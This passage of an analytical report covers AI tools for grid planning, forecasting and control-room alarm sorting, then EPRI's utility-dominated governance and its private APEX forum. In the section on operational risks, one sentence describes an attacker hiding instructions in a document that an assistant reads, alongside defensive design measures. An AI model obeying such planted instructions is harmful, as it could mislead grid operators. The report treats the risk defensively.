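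GridFM, a three-year, $14.2 million effort, may be the biggest grid project for planning new loads. Its partners include NVIDIA, Con Edison, National Grid and New York's grid operator, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. The goal is a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, the American Public Power Association reported. At that speed, a planner could test 100 possible data center sites within a day, simulating each site for every hour of a year with each of 1,000 lines or power plants out of service in turn, for a total of 876 million scenarios.

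Another project, led by Arizona State University, will look for the most critical scenarios among thousands of combinations of demand, new technology and extreme weather, according to *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (ASU News, 2026). Nine national laboratories, including PNNL, are also working on a platform to advise grid operators in real time (PNNL, 2026).

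The program's overall aim is to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%, according to the Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy*. At that speed, a 100-day study would take one to five days. But the department selected its first projects only in July 2026, so it is much too early for results.

Earlier promises were similar. pv magazine USA's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024) reported that the software company Pearl Street had promised to cut the first phase of MISO's studies of new power plants from months to one day. According to POWER Magazine, Hitachi and SPP aimed to cut analysis time by 80% and expected to reach the project's first milestones by last winter.

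Texas has the greatest need for faster studies. In June 2026, large customers were asking ERCOT for 438 GW, nearly 90% of it for data centers (Robert Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). That is almost five times the average demand of all US data centers in EPRI's High scenario for 2030, so developers can't build most of it. ERCOT and MIT are working together on machine learning for interconnection planning (Rod Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). An ERCOT research program will also test machine learning for calculating power flows, along with better models of large loads (Energy Central, *ERCOT launches grid transformation research initiative*).

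Faster studies help most when a site needs little or no grid construction. Suppose simulations take six months of a two-year study process, and AI cuts the simulation time by 80%. The developer saves nearly five months, which hardly matters if the site then has to wait for a new transmission line. A quick study could still help by showing the developer a better site before anyone commits to building the line.

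### Forecasting demand

Utilities have used statistical models to forecast demand for decades. Machine learning extends this by finding patterns in past demand, weather, prices and the calendar that people would struggle to write down as rules. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a tool for forecasting how much energy batteries are holding and how much power large flexible loads will use. These loads are hard to predict from the weather alone because a cryptocurrency miner, for example, may shut down when power prices rise.

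Suppose the operator of the 10 GW region in the earlier examples forecasts the next day's peak with a typical error of 3%, or 300 MW. It has to keep at least that much extra generation ready. If AI reduces the error to 2%, the operator can leave another 100 MW switched off on most days and save fuel. But the region still needs those plants on the hottest day of the year, so a better daily forecast adds little capacity.

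AI can do less to improve the forecasts that have cost PJM's customers so much. Those forecasts depend on which data centers companies will build over the next several years, and past demand provides very little information about that.

Once an operator has a forecast, it must decide which power plants to start and when, a problem called unit commitment. A large plant may need hours to start, so the choice for 6 p.m. affects the choices for noon and midnight, and the number of possible combinations becomes very large. EPRI ran a competition from November 2025 to March 2026, with data based on the Irish power system, to see whether AI could solve this problem faster without losing accuracy. If it can, planners will be able to test many more scenarios in the same time.

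### Sorting alarms in the control room

When a major line fails, a control room can receive a flood of alarms within seconds. Many result from the same fault, and some may be "chattering", switching on and off repeatedly because of a faulty sensor. The operator has to find the original problem quickly.

EPRI's aLLarMa is a prototype that lets operators ask about alarms in plain English. It stores the alarms in a database that also records how equipment is connected. An operator can ask for all the voltage alarms at one substation, for example, and get a table, a diagram and a written explanation. New operators can choose longer explanations than experienced ones. A recent version also suggests basic actions.

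EPRI says the tool keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations", the false statements such models sometimes produce. That claim is too strong, because the language model could still misinterpret the question or explain a correct table badly, though the design could well prevent the tool from reporting an alarm that isn't in the database. A wrong suggested action would be worse, because an operator under pressure may follow it.

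Anyone can try aLLarMa online, which makes it more open than most vendors' tools. EPRI lists faster decisions among the tool's benefits but doesn't report how much time it saves. A simple test would be to replay past events, such as the July 2024 disturbance in Virginia, to operators with and without the tool and compare how quickly they decide.

### Wrong answers, missing records and bad data

EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with work where errors are easy to spot and do little harm, such as drafting and summarizing. It recommends that engineers review anything that affects safety, reliability or legal compliance. This is sensible, but review takes time, and reviewers may become less careful after seeing many correct answers.

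Utilities also need to know afterward why an AI system gave the advice it did. NERC could trace the July 2024 loss of load to the third voltage dip because equipment had recorded events to within milliseconds. If an AI system had advised the operators that evening, investigators would have needed its version, the data it received, its recommendation and what the operators did next. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said most utilities couldn't reconstruct such a record. Wilden found that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit were holding back wider use. At ERCOT, Tirupati and Fu argued in *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (2025) for systems whose reasoning operators can inspect, using large flexible loads as their example.

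Poor data limits even a very good model. EPRI Journal calls data readiness one of utilities' most urgent AI challenges. If the database lists the wrong capacity for a line, a faster study will still produce the wrong answer. Some important data may not exist. Before the Virginia event, planners lacked information on how data centers' backup systems would respond to repeated voltage dips. A model trained on the grid's earlier behavior would have missed the danger too.

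Connecting AI to operational systems also gives hackers more ways in. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that an assistant reads. EPRI designed aLLarMa so that a utility can run it on its own server or a laptop with no internet connection. If AI tools can't control equipment directly, a compromised assistant could still mislead an operator but couldn't open a circuit breaker.

### New York's audit

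New York's Public Service Commission has started to examine these risks. On September 17, 2026, it gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies, Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported. The commission is concerned about hallucinations, bias, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. It plans to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted standards for governing AI.

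The known uses in New York are fairly modest. Con Edison uses AI in customer service and inspections. The New York Power Authority analyzes drone images to manage vegetation near its lines, and National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help find grid capacity for large customers.

The order defines AI as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That could include forecasting software that utilities have used for years without trouble. A complete list of AI tools will be less useful than one that separates them by what happens when they fail. Errors by a customer service chatbot are annoying, but bad advice from a control room tool could contribute to a blackout.

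### Could AI make up for its own demand?

One of the few gains stated in megawatts comes from Oregon. In October 2025, Portland General Electric and GridCARE said that generative AI and flexible resources would make room for another 80 MW of data centers in 2026 and more than 400 MW by 2029, according to the blog post *How AI is Rewiring the Grid* (2025). Only part of that gain would come from AI, since the plan also relies on flexible resources. EPRI's scenarios imply that average US data center demand will grow by 22 to 69 GW between 2024 and 2030, and it would take about 275 gains of 80 MW to match even the lower figure.

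The 80 MW of room on the grid lets more data centers connect, so it raises total electricity use rather than saving energy. To offset its own consumption, AI would have to reduce waste elsewhere. US power lines lose roughly 4% of the electricity they carry, or about 170 TWh a year. If AI could cut those losses by a tenth, it would save about 17 TWh. That is a third to two-thirds of what AI uses today, but only 3% to 9% of the growth in data center electricity use that EPRI expects by 2030.

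AI has a better chance of offsetting the cost. If a household pays 15 cents per kWh, the 10% improvement that the Energy Department is aiming for would save 1.5 cents per kWh, nearly twice what data centers now seem to add through PJM's capacity market. The department would have to meet its goal, and utilities would have to pass on the savings.

AI could probably help most by allowing existing equipment to serve more peak demand. NERC's forecast implies a summer peak of around 930 GW across the areas it covers, which include much of Canada. If better planning and operation allowed the same plants and lines to serve 1% more, they could meet about 9 GW of additional demand, or between an eighth and two-fifths of the data center growth in EPRI's scenarios. A 1% gain sounds achievable, but grid operators would have to measure it on real networks when power is short before planners could safely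 build less.

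## Who steers EPRI, and what can an invitation-only forum add?

Power companies steer EPRI. They hold most of its board seats and provide most of its money, while regulators and other outsiders mainly advise. An invitation-only forum could help officials exchange information more frankly than they can in public. It also gives EPRI, which is close to the power industry, private access to that industry's regulators.

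### Half a billion dollars a year

After the 1965 blackout that led to EPRI's creation, power was largely back within 12 hours, according to EPRI, but public and political scrutiny of the industry went on for years. The World Energy Council (2026) says EPRI was founded in 1972. EPRI describes itself as independent.

In EPRI's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, it reported revenue of $509.6 million for 2025.

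| Source of revenue | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | $244.4 million | 48% |
| Extra payments for particular projects | $194.5 million | 38% |
| Federal and state contracts and grants | $67.3 million | 13% |
| Royalties and sales of reports | $3.5 million | 1% |

Most of EPRI's members are electric utilities, but they also include other businesses, government agencies and regulators. Many members pay for membership and also fund projects that interest them. Companies with a seat on the board supplied about 45% of membership fees and 32% of supplemental funding, which includes both project payments and government grants. Their contributions totaled roughly $194 million, or 38% of EPRI's revenue. Adding the other members' fees brings the members' share of revenue to at least 64%.

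Government money nearly doubled in 2025, from $34.4 million, an increase larger than EPRI's total growth that year. Project payments from other sources fell by about 10%.

EPRI has little financial slack. ProPublica's *Electric Power Research Institute Inc*, a compilation of its tax filings, shows that its expenses exceeded its revenue in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2025, EPRI's research revenue again fell slightly short of its costs, and investment income made up the difference. EPRI would therefore notice if a few large utilities declined to renew.

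AI appears to be a small part of what the members pay for, though EPRI's accounts have no separate line for AI, data centers or APEX. Nuclear research made up 36% of spending in 2025.

### Do electricity customers pay the dues?

Customers probably often cover their utility's payments to EPRI through their rates. A utility commission decides which costs a utility can include in its rates, and research that may improve service is easier to justify than lobbying. If the commission rejects a cost, shareholders pay it.

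A contract between East Kentucky Power Cooperative and EPRI became public in 2025 because Kentucky's utility commission asked for it. The cooperative had agreed to pay EPRI at least $250,000 a year from 2023 to 2025 for research outside the nuclear program. Because a cooperative has no outside shareholders, its customers ultimately bear this cost whatever the commission decides about rates.

The cost per household is very small. EPRI's paperwork lists the cooperative's distribution volume as 12,969 GWh a year. Spread over that volume, the $250,000 minimum adds about 20 cents a year to the average American home's electricity bill. Even a payment several times larger would be too small to notice.

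Customers might reasonably care more about who directs the research. East Kentucky Power's minimum payment is about 0.1% of EPRI's membership revenue, yet its representative Anthony Campbell sat on EPRI's board in April 2025. The households that helped pay for the membership had no comparable seat, though a cooperative's customers elect the people who run it.

### A board of utility executives

EPRI's board has 40 seats, and people from member companies held up to 36 of them in 2025. EPRI's *Board of Directors Committee Charters* (2024) reserve a majority of the seats, 23, for members of three American trade associations: 16 for investor-owned utilities, four for publicly owned ones and three for rural cooperatives.

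EPRI's *Board of Directors Roster* (2025) has 38 names. Thirty-two of them worked for companies or public agencies that produce power, deliver it or run grids, including utilities in Ireland, France, South Africa and South Korea. The other six were:

- Marc Spieler of NVIDIA
- Clara Poletti of ARERA, Italy's energy regulator
- Nat Keohane of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a climate policy nonprofit
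- Tim Lieuwen of the Georgia Institute of Technology
- Jay Horine of J.P. Morgan Securities
- Yancy Lindsey, retired from the US Navy

The Executive Committee holds the real power, since it can do most of what the board can between board meetings. It approves EPRI's yearly financial plan, oversees what members pay, and works out strategy with the chief executive. It also reviews his performance and approves his pay, which was about $2.9 million in 2024, including benefits. According to EPRI's *Board Committees* (2025), ten of the committee's 11 members came from utilities, power producers or grid companies. The eleventh, Horine, works for an investment bank. Such banks earn fees when utilities raise money.

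Utility executives kept the top posts in 2026. In May, Michael Innocenzo of Exelon became chair and Matthew Ketschke of Consolidated Edison became first vice chair, the American Public Power Association reported.

Some of the people and companies in earlier sections have had seats on EPRI's board. Joe Dominguez of Constellation, who endorsed DCFlex, sat on both the board and its Executive Committee. NVIDIA has a director at EPRI, helped found OPAI, and owns part of Emerald AI, whose software EPRI has been testing. Dominguez's endorsement is therefore partly an insider's, and NVIDIA has an interest in the software as well as a vote in the institute that tests it, though these ties don't make the test results wrong.

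The directors don't all want the same things. Constellation sells power and gains when capacity is expensive, while a publicly owned utility such as the Sacramento Municipal Utility District has to buy the power it can't produce. Exelon and Constellation have opposed each other at FERC over who should pay for the grid when a data center sits beside a power plant. But nearly all of them benefit from rising demand. A regulated utility earns a return on its investments, so heavy construction is usually good for its shareholders.

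### What outsiders can decide

EPRI has an Advisory Council for people outside the industry. In September 2026, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents US state commissions, appointed two regulators to the council, Mike La Rosa of Florida and Jeremy McDiarmid of Massachusetts. NARUC's *Florida PSC Commissioner La Rosa and Massachusetts DPU Chairman McDiarmid Appointed* (2026) describes the council as also representing academic, environmental and scientific organizations, finance and business. The council advises EPRI on political, economic and social trends and helps set its research priorities.

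Consumers have also been represented on the council. *2025 Mid Year Meeting Bios and Headshots* (2025), from NASUCA, the association of state consumer advocates, lists a council seat among the posts held by Ayers, an advocate from North Carolina. Consumer advocates represent customers in utility cases and often oppose utilities' requests.

The council's clearest power is over the choice of external directors, which it shares with the board. When an external seat opens, the board's Governance and Nominating Committee, on which utilities are well represented, sets the criteria, such as experience as a regulator. The council, the board and EPRI's managers can all suggest names. A search committee formed by the council's leaders vets the candidates, and the board's committee then evaluates and ranks those the council proposes.

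Under EPRI's charters, the Executive Committee controls the budget. A council member who thinks EPRI should study whether a region has too many data centers can argue for the study but can't fund it.

Industry also has its own advisory channels. EPRI's staff invite industry leaders to the sector council that covers power delivery, where they meet twice a year and help shape EPRI's research priorities and major objectives.

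The arrangement makes sense for most of what EPRI does. A utility that wants to know why its boiler tubes crack should help choose the research on them, and its customers also gain if the plant runs longer. The arrangement makes less sense for questions where utilities and their customers have opposing interests, such as who should pay for a new transmission line.

### What officials could gain in private

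EPRI calls APEX a "force multiplier" that speeds up the exchange of research. But the research in APEX's library is already public, so officials don't need a private meeting to read it. The best argument for a closed forum is that officials can share information they would not publish.

For example, a developer negotiating contract terms with utilities in several states can tell each one that its neighbor has offered a better deal. In the earlier example of a half-used data center, a minimum payment of 80% left other customers to cover $4 million a year. If the utility lowers the minimum to 60% because it believes a rival has done so, those customers cover $8 million. Published tariffs are easy to compare, but the contracts behind them are often confidential. Regulators who could speak frankly with each other might at least find out whether the rival offer exists.

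Officials could also admit mistakes. Suppose a commission approved a tariff with an exit fee that turned out to be far too low. Admitting this at a public conference could embarrass the commission and help one side in the next case, but telling 20 colleagues from other states and countries could save them from repeating the error. EPRI says organizations make costly mistakes of this kind when they work alone, and being able to share them seems to be an advantage of a small group that meets repeatedly.

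Some matters should stay private for security. For example, planners might want to discuss which combination of faults would disconnect the most data centers from the grid, and an attacker could use that information.

Sensitive material can reach the wrong members even in a closed group, especially one with an international membership. In February 2023, EPRI learned that it had misclassified some nuclear research covered by US export controls, so members and funders without authorization could access it. EPRI responded responsibly by reporting itself to the Department of Energy, reviewing its research and retraining its staff. By the end of 2025, it had not heard of any penalty.

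All these benefits depend on members sharing their own experience. If EPRI mainly presents its papers at an APEX meeting, a public webinar would work as well and reach more people.

### What the public would miss

APEX is about a month old, so the objections to it concern its design rather than its actions. The most serious concerns how regulators make decisions. State commissions decide rate cases much as courts do, on evidence that all sides can see and challenge, and most forbid their members to discuss a pending case privately with one side.

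APEX's published membership doesn't mention utilities, which lowers the risk of a plain violation. The harder problem is general evidence that later becomes important in a particular case. For example, a commissioner might spend a morning at APEX on an EPRI paper that found new demand can lower average prices. A month later, a utility might cite the same paper when it asks her to approve a low rate for a data center. The consumer advocate can challenge the paper in the hearing, but may not know that the commissioner has already heard EPRI present it and answer questions, with nobody there to argue the other side.

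The utility in that case could easily have someone on EPRI's board. PPL, whose data center tariff went before Pennsylvania's commission, had Vincent Sorgi on the Executive Committee in April 2025. La Rosa's commission in Florida regulates a subsidiary of Duke Energy, and Duke's Brian Savoy chaired EPRI's Audit Committee. These connections are public and ordinary, and commissioners often attend industry events, but a private series of meetings makes the connections harder for outsiders to follow.

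State open-meeting laws set a further limit. In many states, a majority of commissioners can't discuss official business together without public notice. Two members of a three-person commission are a majority, so only one commissioner could safely attend the discussion.

It is unclear whether consumer advocates have seats in APEX. Descriptions of APEX include government and "public benefit organizations", and a state advocate's office could count as either. EPRI would know whom to invite, because it has had an advocate on its Advisory Council. Leaving advocates out would be a serious gap, because they brought many of the complaints about data center costs in PJM and know the details better than most commissioners do.

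Communities near data centers have an even weaker claim under the published lists. They live with the noise, the exhaust from backup generators and the new power lines. APEX's library includes a paper on community-centered development, but EPRI introduces it by saying that "continued data center development is crucial" for commerce and quality of life. A town still deciding whether it wants a data center may not accept that premise.

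### A forum with a view on AI rules

EPRI says on APEX's page, without giving an example, that countries and companies sometimes write AI governance frameworks "in ways that stifle innovation" and make themselves less competitive. This is surely true of some rules, and conflicting requirements in 50 states can cost companies a lot without making anyone safer. But EPRI doesn't mention that a government might also have too few rules or adopt them too late.

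That omission matters because regulators are among the intended members. FERC ordered reliability standards for data centers only after gigawatts of demand had repeatedly dropped off the grid in Virginia. Such standards cost developers money and may slow some projects, but it would have been wrong to count that against them out of worry about stifling innovation.

EPRI also says APEX brings decision-makers together "to accelerate adoption of future-facing industry innovation". This is hard to reconcile with its other promise, that members will make their own decisions from the evidence. The evidence might give a regulator reason to wait, for example if nobody has tested a control-room assistant on real operators. A neutral forum would be as useful to officials who reject a technology as to those who approve it.

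EPRI has reasonable answers to much of this. APEX has no power to decide anything, and its members keep their own legal duties. EPRI is a tax-exempt scientific organization whose mission is to work "for the benefit of society", and any critic can read its main studies on data centers. Its charters require external directors on the Audit Committee, which oversees the conflict-of-interest policy. When a possible conflict arises on the board, an external director or another disinterested member of the Executive Committee leads the discussion. Outside directors also have little money at stake. Keohane, for example, received $6,693 in 2024, according to ProPublica.

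These safeguards work best against a narrow conflict, such as a director voting on a contract with his own company, and do much less about an interest that almost the whole board shares. If 32 of 38 directors come from organizations that tend to gain when demand grows, none of them has an unusual conflict, and there may be nobody to step aside. The conflict policy also doesn't determine who gets an invitation to APEX or which evidence members hear.

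### Does industry money change the findings?

Medicine has the best evidence on this question. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favorable results for its product 27% more often than other studies, and reached favorable conclusions 34% more often. The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsors may get favorable results through choices those checks miss, such as which treatment to compare the product with.

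A study closer to EPRI's field, *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022), used software to measure the tone of reports from academic energy centers. Centers with fossil fuel funding wrote more favorably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centers less dependent on that funding were more neutral about gas and favored solar and hydropower. The study can't show that the money changed the centers' views, because companies may choose to fund centers that already agree with them.

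Neither case is quite like EPRI's, because a drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug has a much more direct stake than one of hundreds of companies that share the cost of a forecast. The nearest equivalent at EPRI is the work with Emerald AI, whose employees wrote most of the accounts of their own product's trials.

EPRI's forecast gives no sign of a bias toward growth. Its Medium scenario for data center demand is lower than the central estimate from the government laboratory at Berkeley, which doesn't have the same funders. If EPRI's forecast leaned toward what utilities want, it should be higher. DCFlex also promotes flexibility, which could let utilities build less. A group of companies that cared only about investing more would be unlikely to choose that.

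EPRI's work on prices is more open to the charge. *Win-Win Watts* reaches a cautious conclusion, but its title is more optimistic, and the price studies it relies on predate PJM's higher capacity charges. A consumer group could have used the same average-price rule and led with the cases in which households lose. Such choices are hard to spot in a meeting where everyone has read the same paper, so APEX's members would learn more if EPRI regularly invited researchers who disagree with it.

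### Other ways to run a forum

Several other groups bring people together on AI and electricity, and they have made different choices about who takes part.

| Forum | Members | Who can take part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | Regulators, governments, laboratories, universities, philanthropies and others | People EPRI invites | Library of papers from EPRI's other programs |
| AI Energy Management Alliance | AI and energy companies | Member companies | Advocacy for flexible data centers |
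| National Academies workshop | None | Anyone could register | Two days of public sessions |
| World Energy Council | More than 3,000 organizations in over 100 countries | Mostly members | Events, joint programs and a World Energy Congress |
| International Energy Agency | National governments | Mostly government officials | Published forecasts and advice |

The AI Energy Management Alliance is the most openly partisan of them. Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI lead it, and its members include the AI company Anthropic and the power companies NRG and Constellation. Heatmap's *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026) reports that the alliance grew out of a trade association that had promoted demand response since 2014. Varun Sivaram, who heads Emerald AI, called it the only such group "laser focused on flexible AI data centers".

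A regulator who meets the alliance knows what it wants, which is useful, and a trade group can still be right. Abraham Silverman, a former lawyer for New Jersey's utility regulator who has no part in the alliance, told Heatmap that effective flexibility would save consumers an enormous amount. But the alliance overlaps with EPRI. NVIDIA and Constellation both had people on EPRI's board in 2025, and Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI all take part in EPRI's technical programs. A commissioner who hears both groups make the case for flexible data centers might count them as two independent opinions when they are partly the same.

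At the other extreme, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, scheduled a workshop called *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* for October 26 and 27, a week before APEX's launch. Anyone could register for the roughly 14 hours of planned sessions, in person or online. The Academies usually publish summaries of their workshops, so people who weren't there can check what the speakers claimed. But a commissioner is unlikely to describe her own commission's mistakes on a webcast, and a single workshop can't build the trust that comes from meeting the same people for years.

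EPRI already leads the US committee of the World Energy Council, a network much larger than APEX, with more than 3,000 member organizations from government, business, universities and civil society. The council dates from 1923 and planned to hold its congress in Riyadh in October. It is far too big for a candid talk about exit fees, so APEX could offer a place for one. But the council's existence weakens the claim that officials around the world are facing these problems alone.

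The International Energy Agency is the only intergovernmental body in the table, and its member governments can be held to account at home for what they do there. Its 2025 forecast of data center demand is public, so the Berkeley researchers could compare their figures with it and explain the difference. But national governments have little say in the rate for a data center in Indiana or Georgia, which the state commission decides.

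For American regulators, NARUC is the most obvious alternative to APEX. It has existed since 1889, and its members are the agencies that regulate utilities in the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. It could hold private discussions about contracts without having an industry institute control the invitations. APEX would still offer participants that NARUC can't easily bring in: regulators from other countries, national laboratories, and EPRI's engineers, who can explain what a voltage dip does to a data center.

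EPRI could make APEX less secretive while keeping most of the benefits of privacy. Many policy forums use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what was said but not who said it. Under that rule, APEX could publish its agendas and a short summary of each meeting. It could also bar discussion of pending cases and give consumer advocates a fixed number of seats. A commissioner could still admit that an exit fee was too low, and an advocate in her state would at least know the subject had come up.
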